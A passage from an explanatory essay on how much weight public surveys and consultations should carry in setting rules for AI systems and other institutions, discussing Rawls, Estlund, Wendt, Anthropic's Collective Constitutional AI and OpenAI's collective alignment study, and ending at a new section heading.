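John Rawls tried to address that disagreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought free people will always hold different religions and philosophies, many of them reasonable. They can still reach what he called an overlapping consensus, in which each person supports some shared political principles for reasons drawn from her own outlook. A Christian might oppose ranking patients by race because God made everyone in his image, and a utilitarian because it would cause great suffering. Rawls's idea of public reason is that fundamental political rules need a justification all reasonable citizens could accept. By that standard, the hospital couldn't defend its ranking to the woman by telling her that utilitarianism is true.

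The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, work out what this would involve for cars. They reject a compromise between groups because it would last only as long as the balance of power behind it. They think a regulator should first use empirical research to find out which relevant convictions citizens share. She should then try to fit those convictions together, revising any of them if necessary, and choose the most plausible overall set. For example, people may believe both that everyone has a right to mobility and that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. These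 beliefs conflict when a car passes a cyclist. Brändle and Schmidt suggest it could help to consider that the cyclist is more easily hurt, and that it seems unfair to make her bear most of a danger that the car's speed and mass create.

Brändle and Schmidt would use the Moral Machine's results as limited evidence about shared convictions, but they warn against treating the majority's choice as enough to legitimise a political decision. If citizens share too few convictions to settle how self-driving cars should behave, the law could hold the cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They accept that a society might even have to ban the cars.

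This approach gives the dissenter more than a vote count does, because the regulator owes her reasons she could accept. But the regulator owes such reasons only to citizens who count as reasonable, and someone has to decide who they are. Philosophers also disagree about why anyone should accept public reason itself. In *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, Andersson argues that two recent defences of it, based on political autonomy and political community, would often become reasons to oppose it in realistic circumstances.

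### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls also proposed thinking about fair principles by imagining that we choose them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing our own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested a version of this with 2,508 online participants in five studies. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer programs and could earn a bonus for a larger harvest. Some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which helped players with good fields, or help the worst-off players. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

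The veil made people more likely to help the worst-off. It multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3 in the first study, by 2.6 in the much larger second study, and by 2.2 in the third, where people moved a figure around the field themselves. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise a share of 50 per cent to about 72 per cent. People's remarks about fairness predicted their choices behind the veil much better than their politics or attitudes to risk did.

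The researchers then asked participants what they would choose if they played again in a different field. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. The veil did not have the same effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it. Of these, 29 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

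The veil had no clear effect in the fifth study, where the researchers showed the outcomes in charts but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them. *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee's (2023) summary for general readers, gives little indication of this, reporting that the preference for helping the disadvantaged appeared in all five versions. Weidinger and colleagues think the descriptions prompted people to reason morally. But the phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have drawn sympathy, which would make part of the result a framing effect.

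The experiment is a promising way to reduce self-interest in a survey, but it did not produce the agreement Rawls had in mind. He expected people behind the veil to reach the same conclusion because they would know nothing that set them apart. The participants chose alone, kept their own attitudes to risk and politics, and did not all choose the same rule. The majority preferred one of two rules for a game with a maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50, and none of the participants gave a hospital permission to rank them.

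### Asking for objections

A poll that records what people object to and why can still help someone who wants to justify a rule to each person. Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 respondents favour ranking by recovery and 400 oppose it. Of the opponents, 250 say they distrust computers and 120 say waiting in line is fairer. The other 30 say the software would give lower scores to patients with certain disabilities who are as likely as anyone to survive on a ventilator.

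Those 30 are only 3 per cent of the sample, but their objection may be the most important finding in the survey, and it would be just as good if only one respondent had raised it. The manager can check the hospital's records to see whether the objection is true. If it is, she can put it to the 600 supporters, many of whom probably favoured the ranking because they thought it would save the most lives. Those supporters would have no reason of their own to keep a feature that turns away patients who would have survived.

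People also seem to care whether a compromise leaves someone out. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to choose between health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, one proposal saves two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while the other saves every group $51. Adding the three savings favours the first proposal, $203 to $153. Multiplying them favours the second, because the product is small when any group gets very little. When adding and multiplying favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the ones favoured by multiplying. A majority's view of compromise is not the third group's consent, but the result suggests that a manager who only adds up benefits may misread what the public wants.

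The manager can't learn from the survey which objections are reasonable. A resident who objects to sharing a ward with patients of another race has also given a reason, but the manager should reject it however many people share it. A random sample may also contain few of the patients whom the ranking would exclude, so she should interview those patients and their families separately.

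## Examine what AI developers claim for public input

AI companies have already run surveys like the hospital's, asking members of the public how a chatbot should behave. They often describe these surveys in democratic terms. A reader can check the description by asking five questions: whom did the company ask, what did it show them, who turned their answers into rules, what changed in the model, and what justification did the company claim?

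Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the two public input exercises with the fullest public records. Each consulted about a thousand people.

### A thousand Americans choose rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains Claude with a method it calls Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, its "constitution", and a model judges which of two answers to a request fits a principle better. Anthropic then uses those judgements to train Claude. Anthropic's employees chose the original principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public choose the principles instead, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

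They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race, because the survey company's tools did not cover it. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team invited only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements.

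Huang and colleagues doubt that the filter biased the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read and talked about AI. The filter probably excluded many people who have no interest in chatbots but whose lives chatbots will affect.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The team supplied 21 starting example statements, seven of them based on principles in Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

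Participants read in the instructions that the results would become rules for training a chatbot, which is more than most poll respondents learn about how their answers will be used. But they saw no examples of how a chatbot would behave under a proposed rule, and they did not discuss the statements together. Someone who agrees that "AI should be respectful" may want a polite chatbot, or one that refuses to criticise her religion.

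The organisers made most of the decisions about how to turn votes into rules. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, hateful, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, along with some it considered technically infeasible, which left 275. For instance, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That is a sensible reason not to use the statement in training, but whether a chatbot should report its users is an important moral question that the public constitution leaves open.

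### A threshold higher than a majority

Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, Huang and colleagues estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. They call the result group-aware consensus. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the first group is much larger, most participants may favour the statement, but the second group's opposition still keeps the score low. The researchers chose this measure to help guard against a "tyranny of the majority".

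The public constitution draws only on statements that scored at least 0.723, roughly the score when 85 per cent of each group agree. A statement that 80 per cent of each group agreed with would score only 0.64 and be left out. Inclusion therefore required near-consensus rather than just a majority, and fewer than half of the 275 statements qualified.

The cutoff score of 0.723 has no moral significance. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two texts to be similar enough for the training method to work and the comparison to be fair. But if Anthropic's employees had written a shorter constitution, the public's would have been shorter too, and some of the statements it included would have been left out with the same votes.

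The protection for minorities also depends on how the software draws the groups. The measure protects a large group that votes differently on many statements, but not a small one with a single serious objection. Suppose disabled people make up 5 per cent of each of the two groups, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so it passes easily.

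The high threshold also excluded statements on some of the hardest questions. One statement put the common good before individual rights and another put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither passed because the two groups disagreed. A chatbot will still get questions about issues like compulsory vaccination, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to make trade-offs between principles. The public constitution therefore gives the least guidance on the kind of question that people usually propose to settle by vote.

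The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging meant that an idea did not get extra weight when several people submitted it. Anthropic says keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team are not sure they made the right choice.

### What the public's rules did to the model

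The researchers found roughly 50 per cent overlap in concepts between the public constitution and Anthropic's. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and access for people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

To test the effect, the team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did almost equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely significant advantage of 22 Elo points for the model trained on Anthropic's rules, which means that people would prefer it in about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. The 2023 announcement had reported no significant difference.

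The clearest benefit appeared in a test of social bias, which measures how often a model relies on a stereotype when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. The public's emphasis on accessibility may explain why the improvement was especially large for disability.

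This is a good result, but the vote did not set the standard for judging it. If the public's rules had made the model more biased, the researchers probably would not have presented that as a benefit of participation. The test result is a reason to adopt these rules, but it would be just as strong a reason if a single employee had written them.

The model trained on the public's rules gave answers to American opinion survey questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the comparison model's were, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. If so, following the public's rules made the model's answers less like the public's. Someone who wants an AI system to "reflect public opinion" therefore has to say whether it should express people's opinions or follow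 their instructions.

None of these tests measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution, but the researchers do give example conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model trained on the public's rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The difference fits the public's preference for objectivity, but the researchers wrote their prompts to bring out such differences, so we can't tell from the examples how common they are. The team also trained both models on the same requests, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", and some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those requests.

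### What reached a released product

Anthropic used the public's rules to train a research model. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is the only part of the public's text known to have been used in an Anthropic product.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. In the announcement, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it does not describe a survey of the public. The constitution's acknowledgements name the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author and thank 17 outside commenters, including AI researchers and a bishop.

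The change of format helps explain why the 2023 exercise had so little lasting effect. Polis produces short, separate statements, which suited the old list. Anthropic now believes that models need to understand why they should behave in a certain way, and a vote on separate sentences does not produce an explanation. A public process could still have reviewed a draft, as the outside commenters did.

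Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution, which it calls the final authority on how Claude should behave. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the company does not say who must approve amendments. He suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Askell and the latest version of Claude, and to say publicly if it overrides either. This would still give the public no part in the decision.

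In 2026 Anthropic also began discussions with philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution and the values it trains Claude to have. These people may well give better advice than a random sample of the public would. But their advice would support the constitution on epistemic grounds, whereas Anthropic originally consulted the public because its own staff had too large a role in choosing Claude's values.

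### OpenAI asks people in 19 countries

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that compared this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The study covered more countries than Anthropic's, but participants had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's people.

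OpenAI chose requests on which people might reasonably want different responses, and showed participants four possible answers to each. Three represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. Using concrete cases avoided the vagueness of principles such as "AI should be respectful", but it also gave OpenAI a great deal of control over the agenda, since nobody could raise a problem that its examples left out.

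OpenAI had a model rank the same answers using the Model Spec, to find where the document and the participants disagreed. It then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the first model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

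OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that participants had little reason to think about. A person who ranks answers to one political request may prefer the most obliging answer, without considering what would happen if a campaign used the same service to send persuasive messages to millions of voters. Such risks are a good reason to review the results before acting on them, but the review also meant that OpenAI decided which of the participants' preferences would count.

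The Model Spec contains firm rules that users can't change and defaults that they can. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's proposed changes to the higher levels of this hierarchy. So participants had more influence over behaviour that a dissatisfied user can often change herself than over the rules that bind everyone.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback and that a process with so many automated steps "may not offer enough legitimacy". It says it never showed participants the final proposals, which may not have matched what they meant. It could easily have fixed this by sending each adopted change to the people whose answers had prompted it and asking whether they supported it.

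### What 80 per cent agreement shows

The study's main finding is that participants agreed with the ranking model about 80 per cent of the time. If agreement means putting a pair of answers in the same order, a model that ranked at random would agree with them 50 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent is well above chance. The result is more impressive because OpenAI chose requests that people were likely to disagree about.

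However, OpenAI explains that it had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. In the many cases that the Model Spec leaves open, the model may simply choose the answer it has learned people tend to like. The agreement could then come from this earlier training and not from the rules that OpenAI wrote.

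OpenAI could separate these explanations by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If the model still agreed with participants 76 per cent of the time, the document would account for only 4 of the 80 percentage points. If agreement fell to 55 per cent, it would account for 25. OpenAI could also have the people who wrote the Model Spec rank a sample of the answers. The company consulted them during its internal review, but says they could not have ranked the hundreds of thousands of responses that the study required.

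A reader also needs to know how often participants agreed with each other. If two participants chosen at random agreed about 80 per cent of the time, the model's 80 per cent agreement with participants would be as good as another participant's, but if they agreed 95 per cent of the time, it would show a large gap between the model and the public.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These are among the subjects on which a company most needs to justify its rules, and an average that also covers honesty shows little about agreement on them.

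Participants saw only sample answers, so even perfect agreement would not show that they accepted the Model Spec as a whole or wanted OpenAI to have the power to write it. It also would not show that the rules are right. The ranking model was trained on one group's preferences and tested against another's, so a prejudice shared by both groups would have raised the score.

### Grants, forums and interviews

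OpenAI had begun to look for public input two years earlier, in 2023, when its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. The teams built and tested methods, but OpenAI did not commit to following their results. The programme is better evidence about which methods people can use than about what the public wants.

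In October 2023, Meta held one of its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. The forum was a deliberative poll, with briefings and small-group discussion, so participants had a better chance to form an opinion than those in the Anthropic or OpenAI studies. But Meta chose the subject and kept the power to decide what to do with the results.

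In March 2026 Anthropic published a far larger study. Nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared, according to the company's research page, *Societal Impacts*. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* states that they came from 159 countries. The research team say they use their findings to change Claude's behaviour and improve the company's products.

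Despite its size, the study wasn't a vote, because the participants were volunteers who already used Claude, and they talked about their own lives rather than choosing between rules. One worker in Colombia was glad that AI had given them time to cook with a parent. A company can learn what people need from stories like this, and Verba thought surveys were best at collecting that kind of information. But the stories can't show whether a chatbot should help a political campaign, and they leave out everyone who avoids Claude because of how it behaves.

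OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes to the Spec and mentions "democratic inputs" among its sources. It says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group from various departments approves the final text. Members of the public still have no vote on the text after three years of grants and surveys.

### Which ground the claims rely on

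Companies give several kinds of reason for these exercises, and some of the reasons require evidence that the exercises did not collect.

| Claim | Ground | What the exercise provided |
|---|---|---|
| Every participant could express views and vote equally (Huang and colleagues) | Fair say | An equal vote among 1,002 people, with no power over released products |
| People whom AI harms most are well placed to recognise the harms (Huang and colleagues) | Epistemic | A general sample, with no separate results for those people |
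| Broad agreement makes it less likely that some groups will reject the rules (Huang and colleagues) | Acceptance | Agreement among participants, but no test of how the public would react |
| Developers have an outsized role in choosing AI's values (Anthropic) | Neither, by itself | Public votes, with many decisions still left to the organisers |
| No single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone (OpenAI) | Fair say, if it means that others should share the decision | Rankings that OpenAI could accept or reject |

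The claim about developers' outsized role resembles the abstention Baum describes. The Anthropic exercise supports his view that designers can't really abstain, since its organisers chose the country, the filter, the examples, the threshold and the wording of the final rules.

In 2026, OpenAI comes close to giving up the epistemic case for public input. The company writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that no correct answer exists, in which case public agreement can't be evidence of one. It could also mean that a correct answer exists but people dispute it. Public agreement might then be evidence, but OpenAI would need some reason to trust its participants on disputed questions, where they agreed with the ranking model least.

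The same document lists maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" among the Model Spec's three goals. That license depends on governments and the public tolerating what the company does, so this is an appeal to acceptance. It is a legitimate business aim, but it would also be a reason to follow unjust public opinion, or to ignore people who are too few to cause trouble.

None of the companies argues that a survey gives it the consent of its users, and any that did would be wrong. According to an article in Lawfare, AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process that signals the consent of the governed. If Anthropic had adopted the public constitution in full, 1,002 people would have helped write it, but Claude's other users would not have consented to it.

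### How much power the companies gave away

*Democratic AI is Possible*, by the researcher Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, proposes a framework of "Democracy Levels" that sets out milestones on the way to democratic control of AI. It counts Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums as initial steps. A reader can grade an exercise in the same spirit by asking how much of the decision the company gave up. At the bottom of a simple scale, the company decides alone. At the next level it takes advice, at the third it must either adopt the result or publicly justify refusing, and at the top the result binds it.

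Participants in the Anthropic exercise had considerable power over the research model, because the team trained it on the statements that passed the threshold and tried to change their wording as little as possible. They had almost no power over the Claude that customers used. OpenAI's participants only gave advice, but their advice changed the rules for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also explained some of its decisions not to follow the advice, though nothing obliged it to.

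No exercise gave participants power the company could not take back. In a research agenda on AI constitutions, Lawfare similarly complains that nobody has set up an inclusive and representative process for contesting them.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes what a real transfer might look like. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and the public. A member of the public would need 100,000 signatures to submit one. An AI company could refuse to train its models on any of the three, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that required one.

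Frazier's council would choose between whole documents, so its members would have to consider how one principle affects another, which participants on Polis didn't have to do. The companies couldn't dissolve the council or overrule its choice. They would still have much influence, because they would write many of the candidate constitutions and their experts would help prepare the training. The proposal is also purely American, although people everywhere use the models. But a dissatisfied American could collect signatures for a different constitution, which would give her more power over the agenda than any company's survey has.

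### Legitimacy and "participation-washing"

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri sees Constitutional AI as a step towards making AI answerable to the public, but an insufficient one. He argues that AI systems increasingly govern people's lives and so need rules that express the shared values and political will of the communities they serve. In his view, a company's constitution has no such community behind it, a problem he calls the "political community deficit". He proposes a public constitutional AI, in which citizens help design the rules and limits.

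Belshaw asks in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* why a private company should make these decisions unilaterally. He quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who writes that Claude's constitution rests on "private, top-down norms rather than a social contract".

Abiri's objection would apply less strongly to the 2023 public constitution than to the one Anthropic's employees wrote, because people outside the company wrote and approved its principles. But it would still apply, because a thousand strangers voting separately on a website are not much of a political community. They never had to justify a rule to someone it would hurt, and they had no way to meet again and change it.

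Other critics worry that consulting the public can do harm by making a company's decisions look more democratic than they are. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project seem legitimate even though those people don't control it. If legislators proposed a law, for example, a company could cite its survey and argue that the public had already been consulted.

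Whether the charge is fair depends on what a company claims. It is hard to make against Huang and colleagues, who say they tried to avoid strong claims that their participants represented the will of the American public. They also warn that their work could do harm if it distracted from public input into how companies are run, or if someone presented the method as suitable for that purpose. OpenAI is less careful when it says that it invests in mechanisms such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A thousand people do not control a company's models when the company selects the answers they rank and may reject their preferences.

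Developers reply that these are first experiments. Anthropic called its findings "very preliminary", and OpenAI called its study a first iteration that it hopes to expand. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* offers a broader defence of consultation led by AI companies. It grants that the result would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions.

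The comparison is encouraging only if the people companies now leave out can make similar corrections. Women who lacked the vote could organise, petition legislators and demand changes to a constitution that bound the government as well as citizens. Someone Anthropic's filter excluded in 2023 has no comparable procedure. She can criticise the company or use another chatbot, but she can't require Anthropic to ask again.

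The reply about first experiments was reasonable in 2023, when nobody knew whether a model could be trained on the public's rules. It gets weaker each year that new exercises give the public no more power than earlier ones did. OpenAI has made some progress, moving from grants that committed it to nothing to a survey that led it to change its rules. Anthropic has interviewed many more people since 2023, but it has not given the public another vote on Claude's constitution.

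## Decide how much weight the poll should carry

A company or hospital that has consulted the public can treat the result as advice, promise to obey it, or take a position in between. The table lists six weights the result could carry, from least to most binding.

| Weight | What the decider does with the result | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Ignores it | The poll fails every test, or nobody may choose the option it favours |
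| Evidence | Becomes more or less confident that the rule is right | The epistemic ground |
| A reason that others can outweigh | Follows it unless she has a better reason not to | Acceptance, or a limited claim to a say |
| Tie-breaker | Follows it when other considerations leave several permissible options | Either ground, even a weak version |
| Default | Applies it to users who don't choose something else | Fair say or acceptance; consent too, for users who knowingly keep it |
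| Binding rule | Obeys it, within moral limits, even if she thinks it mistaken | A fair say through a proper procedure, or consent from everyone it binds |

The epistemic case alone can justify using a poll as evidence or as a tie-breaker, but not as a binding rule. Good evidence can still determine what the hospital does, just as an X-ray can determine whether a surgeon operates, without having authority over the hospital. Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone has authority over everyone else because they know what should be done.

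Weak evidence has little effect unless the decision is close. Suppose the manager thinks a majority of her residents is right 60 per cent of the time on questions like this one. If the arguments leave her undecided between ranking by recovery and ranking by arrival, a majority for recovery makes her 60 per cent confident in it. If the arguments already made her 80 per cent confident in arrival, the same majority would lower her confidence only to about 73 per cent. A poll used as a tie-breaker would therefore affect her decision only in the first case.

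A default suits something like a chatbot's tone, where each user's choice affects mainly that user. It wouldn't work for allocating ventilators, because exempting one patient changes another's chances. Many people also never look at their settings, and someone who doesn't know a default exists hasn't consented to it.

A binding rule is different in kind because, within moral limits, the duty to follow it comes from the decision itself and not from the merits of the option chosen. *The Practice Account of Political Authority* (Wendt, 2025) illustrates this with traffic law. If the state tells people to drive on the right, they have a duty to do so, and they would have had a duty to drive on the left if the state had chosen left. A binding poll would give residents the same power to create duties for the hospital.

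### Obeying a decision that may be wrong

One way to combine the epistemic and democratic grounds is to require a procedure that satisfies both. Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, holds that democratic laws have authority because the procedure that produces them tends to get things right, and because people with very different outlooks can agree that it does. On this view, the procedure need only be modestly reliable, and citizens should obey many of the mistaken laws it produces too, so a law can bind them without proof that it is correct.

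His model is the jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent must not open the cell after a proper trial, and a neighbour who is sure that an acquitted man was guilty must not punish him. But if courts convicted people at random, it is hard to see why either of them should respect the verdict. The general accuracy of trials therefore helps explain why people should respect even a wrong verdict.

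Estlund also argues against relying on fairness alone. The hospital could toss a coin between recovery and arrival, which would save the cost of a survey and give all residents equal influence, since none would have any. Hardly anyone would think a coin toss gave the public what democracy does. Estlund infers that we want people's views to count partly because we expect their judgment to be better than chance. A defender of the fair-say argument could answer that equality requires equal power, which residents don't have if they are all powerless. That is a good reply for theories like Kolodny's, but it doesn't help someone who defends a poll merely because it treats everyone the same.

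Estlund argues that being the best judge doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide, even if accuracy matters. He requires a justification that all "qualified" points of view can accept. A person who thinks his race should rule others does not have a qualified view, so his objections don't count. But a view can be qualified and still be mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund says, it wouldn't follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Likewise, residents who reasonably doubt that the hospital's ethicists are moral experts can reject the ethicists' claim to decide, even if the ethicists are experts. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund accepts his critics' point that he offers little positive argument for this requirement.

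### Whether a survey could qualify

For Estlund, authority belongs to the most accurate procedure among those that all qualified views can accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey picks the better ventilator rule 60 per cent of the time, an assembly of residents that hears evidence 65 per cent, and a panel of ethicists 80 per cent. If some qualified residents reject the panel but all can accept the other two, the assembly has authority and the survey has none, even though the survey does better than chance.

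An ordinary survey may not even be more accurate than a coin toss. Schamberger says that prejudice, self-interest, anxiety and preoccupation with one's own affairs can distort voters' judgement. Estlund doubts that the jury theorem can solve this problem for democracy and looks instead to discussion, in which people can give reasons and correct each other. A survey doesn't include such discussion. Goodin and Spiekermann do rely on the theorem, but Schamberger reports that they prefer representative to direct democracy because representatives have far more opportunity to inform themselves.

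Estlund must also explain why a good procedure binds someone who never agreed to it. His answer, normative consent, is that an arrangement can bind people as if they had consented when it would be wrong for them to refuse. In his example, some members of a society without criminal courts devise a decent system of jury trials, and the others would be wrong to refuse it. It is much harder to show that a patient would be wrong to refuse to be bound by a company's survey, particularly if an elected council could decide instead.

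Wendt doubts that normative consent explains authority even for states. He suspects that the real explanation is an underlying duty, such as the duty to support just institutions. He also argues that such duties, as philosophers have used them so far, don't give a state authority over everyone, because a state can keep the peace as long as enough people comply, whatever their reasons. His own theory relies on people's right to take part in shared practices that secure basic justice and peace. None of this helps a company claim authority, since basic justice and peace don't depend on its survey.

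A deliberative poll, which includes discussion, would come closer to qualifying, especially if an elected council set it up and agreed in advance to follow the result. Estlund deliberately says little about which institutions his theory supports, so he has neither endorsed nor rejected this arrangement.

### Testing opinions against principles

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane combine the grounds differently. Their Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice adapts a method of Rawls's, in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. They start from the public's judgements rather than one person's, and aim for a policy rather than a complete moral theory. The procedure has five steps:

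1. Policymakers screen the survey, discarding answers that depend on wording or passing mood and checking that the sample represents the whole population.
2. Where they can, they compare what people say with what people do.
3. Members of the public discuss the question in citizens' juries or assemblies, if this is feasible.
4. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, test the remaining opinions against the main ethical theories, principles and guidelines.
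5. They recommend a policy, which the ordinary democratic process can accept or reject.

Comparing poll answers with behaviour can mislead. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90 per cent of women who receive that diagnosis do so. They conclude that such survey data are a limited basis for policy. But behaviour can reflect fear or self-interest as well as moral opinion. A driver who approves of cars that sacrifice their passengers, then buys one that protects her, may have meant what she said. Correcting her answer to match her purchase would remove the moral judgement policymakers wanted to test.

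In the fourth step, a public opinion gains support from each theory it fits. More people can accept a policy that several theories justify, and the policy is less likely to be a mistake if any one theory is false. Policymakers should dismiss an opinion that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. If the theories disagree, Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe", though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better capture public views. The poll therefore gives policymakers a substantial reason to follow it where reasonable people disagree, but it carries no weight where ethicists largely agree that the public is wrong.

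Someone must still decide which disagreements and theories are reasonable. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. This gives philosophers considerable control over which public opinions are kept. They also consider choosing principles that are already popular, but this could let a widespread prejudice back in. They want a balance between the two, but the result will depend partly on who chooses that balance. For instance, a committee that added a tradition requiring special respect for the old would find less support for saving the young.

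Counting theories can also mislead when the theories aren't independent. Savulescu and colleagues apply their method using Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and contractualism, which they represent with Rawls's veil of ignorance. They report evidence that people behind the veil often choose as utilitarians would. If so, agreement between utilitarianism and contractualism is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated theories.

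### Injustice that most people accept

John Harris called the Moral Machine's work useless and would give its results no weight. As Savulescu and colleagues present his view, decision-makers should look to moral theory instead. They reply that there is no agreed theory. In the standard trolley case, utilitarians would divert the trolley, some of their opponents think this is wrong, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin. An official could therefore choose whichever theory matched her own prejudices. Most theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases, so excluding the public's intuitions risks what Savulescu and colleagues call the "tyranny of the unusual few".

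Harris has a strong case against letting a majority choose who dies. That case counts against giving a poll authority, but it doesn't show that a regulator learns nothing from one. A survey might reveal an objection that no ethicist had considered, and that objection would deserve attention on its merits.

Wendt gives wide acceptance more weight. In *Compromise, peace and public justification*, he argues that public justification can be a moral reason to compromise, even on an unjust law. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he says that laws people can accept from many perspectives contribute to stability, show respect and help create a community whose members answer to one another. But he denies that a law must be acceptable to be legitimate, because he sees acceptability as one value among several and thinks it sometimes conflicts with justice.

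A decision-maker may have to ask both which rule is best and which rule she should agree to given that others disagree. Wendt's example of having moral reasons to accept a compromise that falls short of justice is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which let some crimes go unpunished for the sake of peace after apartheid.

Some proposals should be rejected before the poll is given any weight. Wendt (2024), in *The limits of compromise*, argues that ordinary moral prohibitions, such as those against killing, lying and stealing, also limit what people may agree to. These prohibitions can be overridden if respecting them would have bad enough consequences, but not merely because breaking them would do slightly more good. If denying a ventilator to a disabled patient who would survive on one violates such a prohibition, the hospital can't make it permissible by finding that most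 residents approve.

A ranking can also have majority support without being acceptable in Wendt's sense. If the 60 per cent of residents who favour a ranking all share one religion, it may be unacceptable from every other perspective in the city. A measure like Anthropic's, which required support from both of its opinion groups, comes closer to Wendt's standard but still leaves out small minorities.

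### Should a car favour the young?

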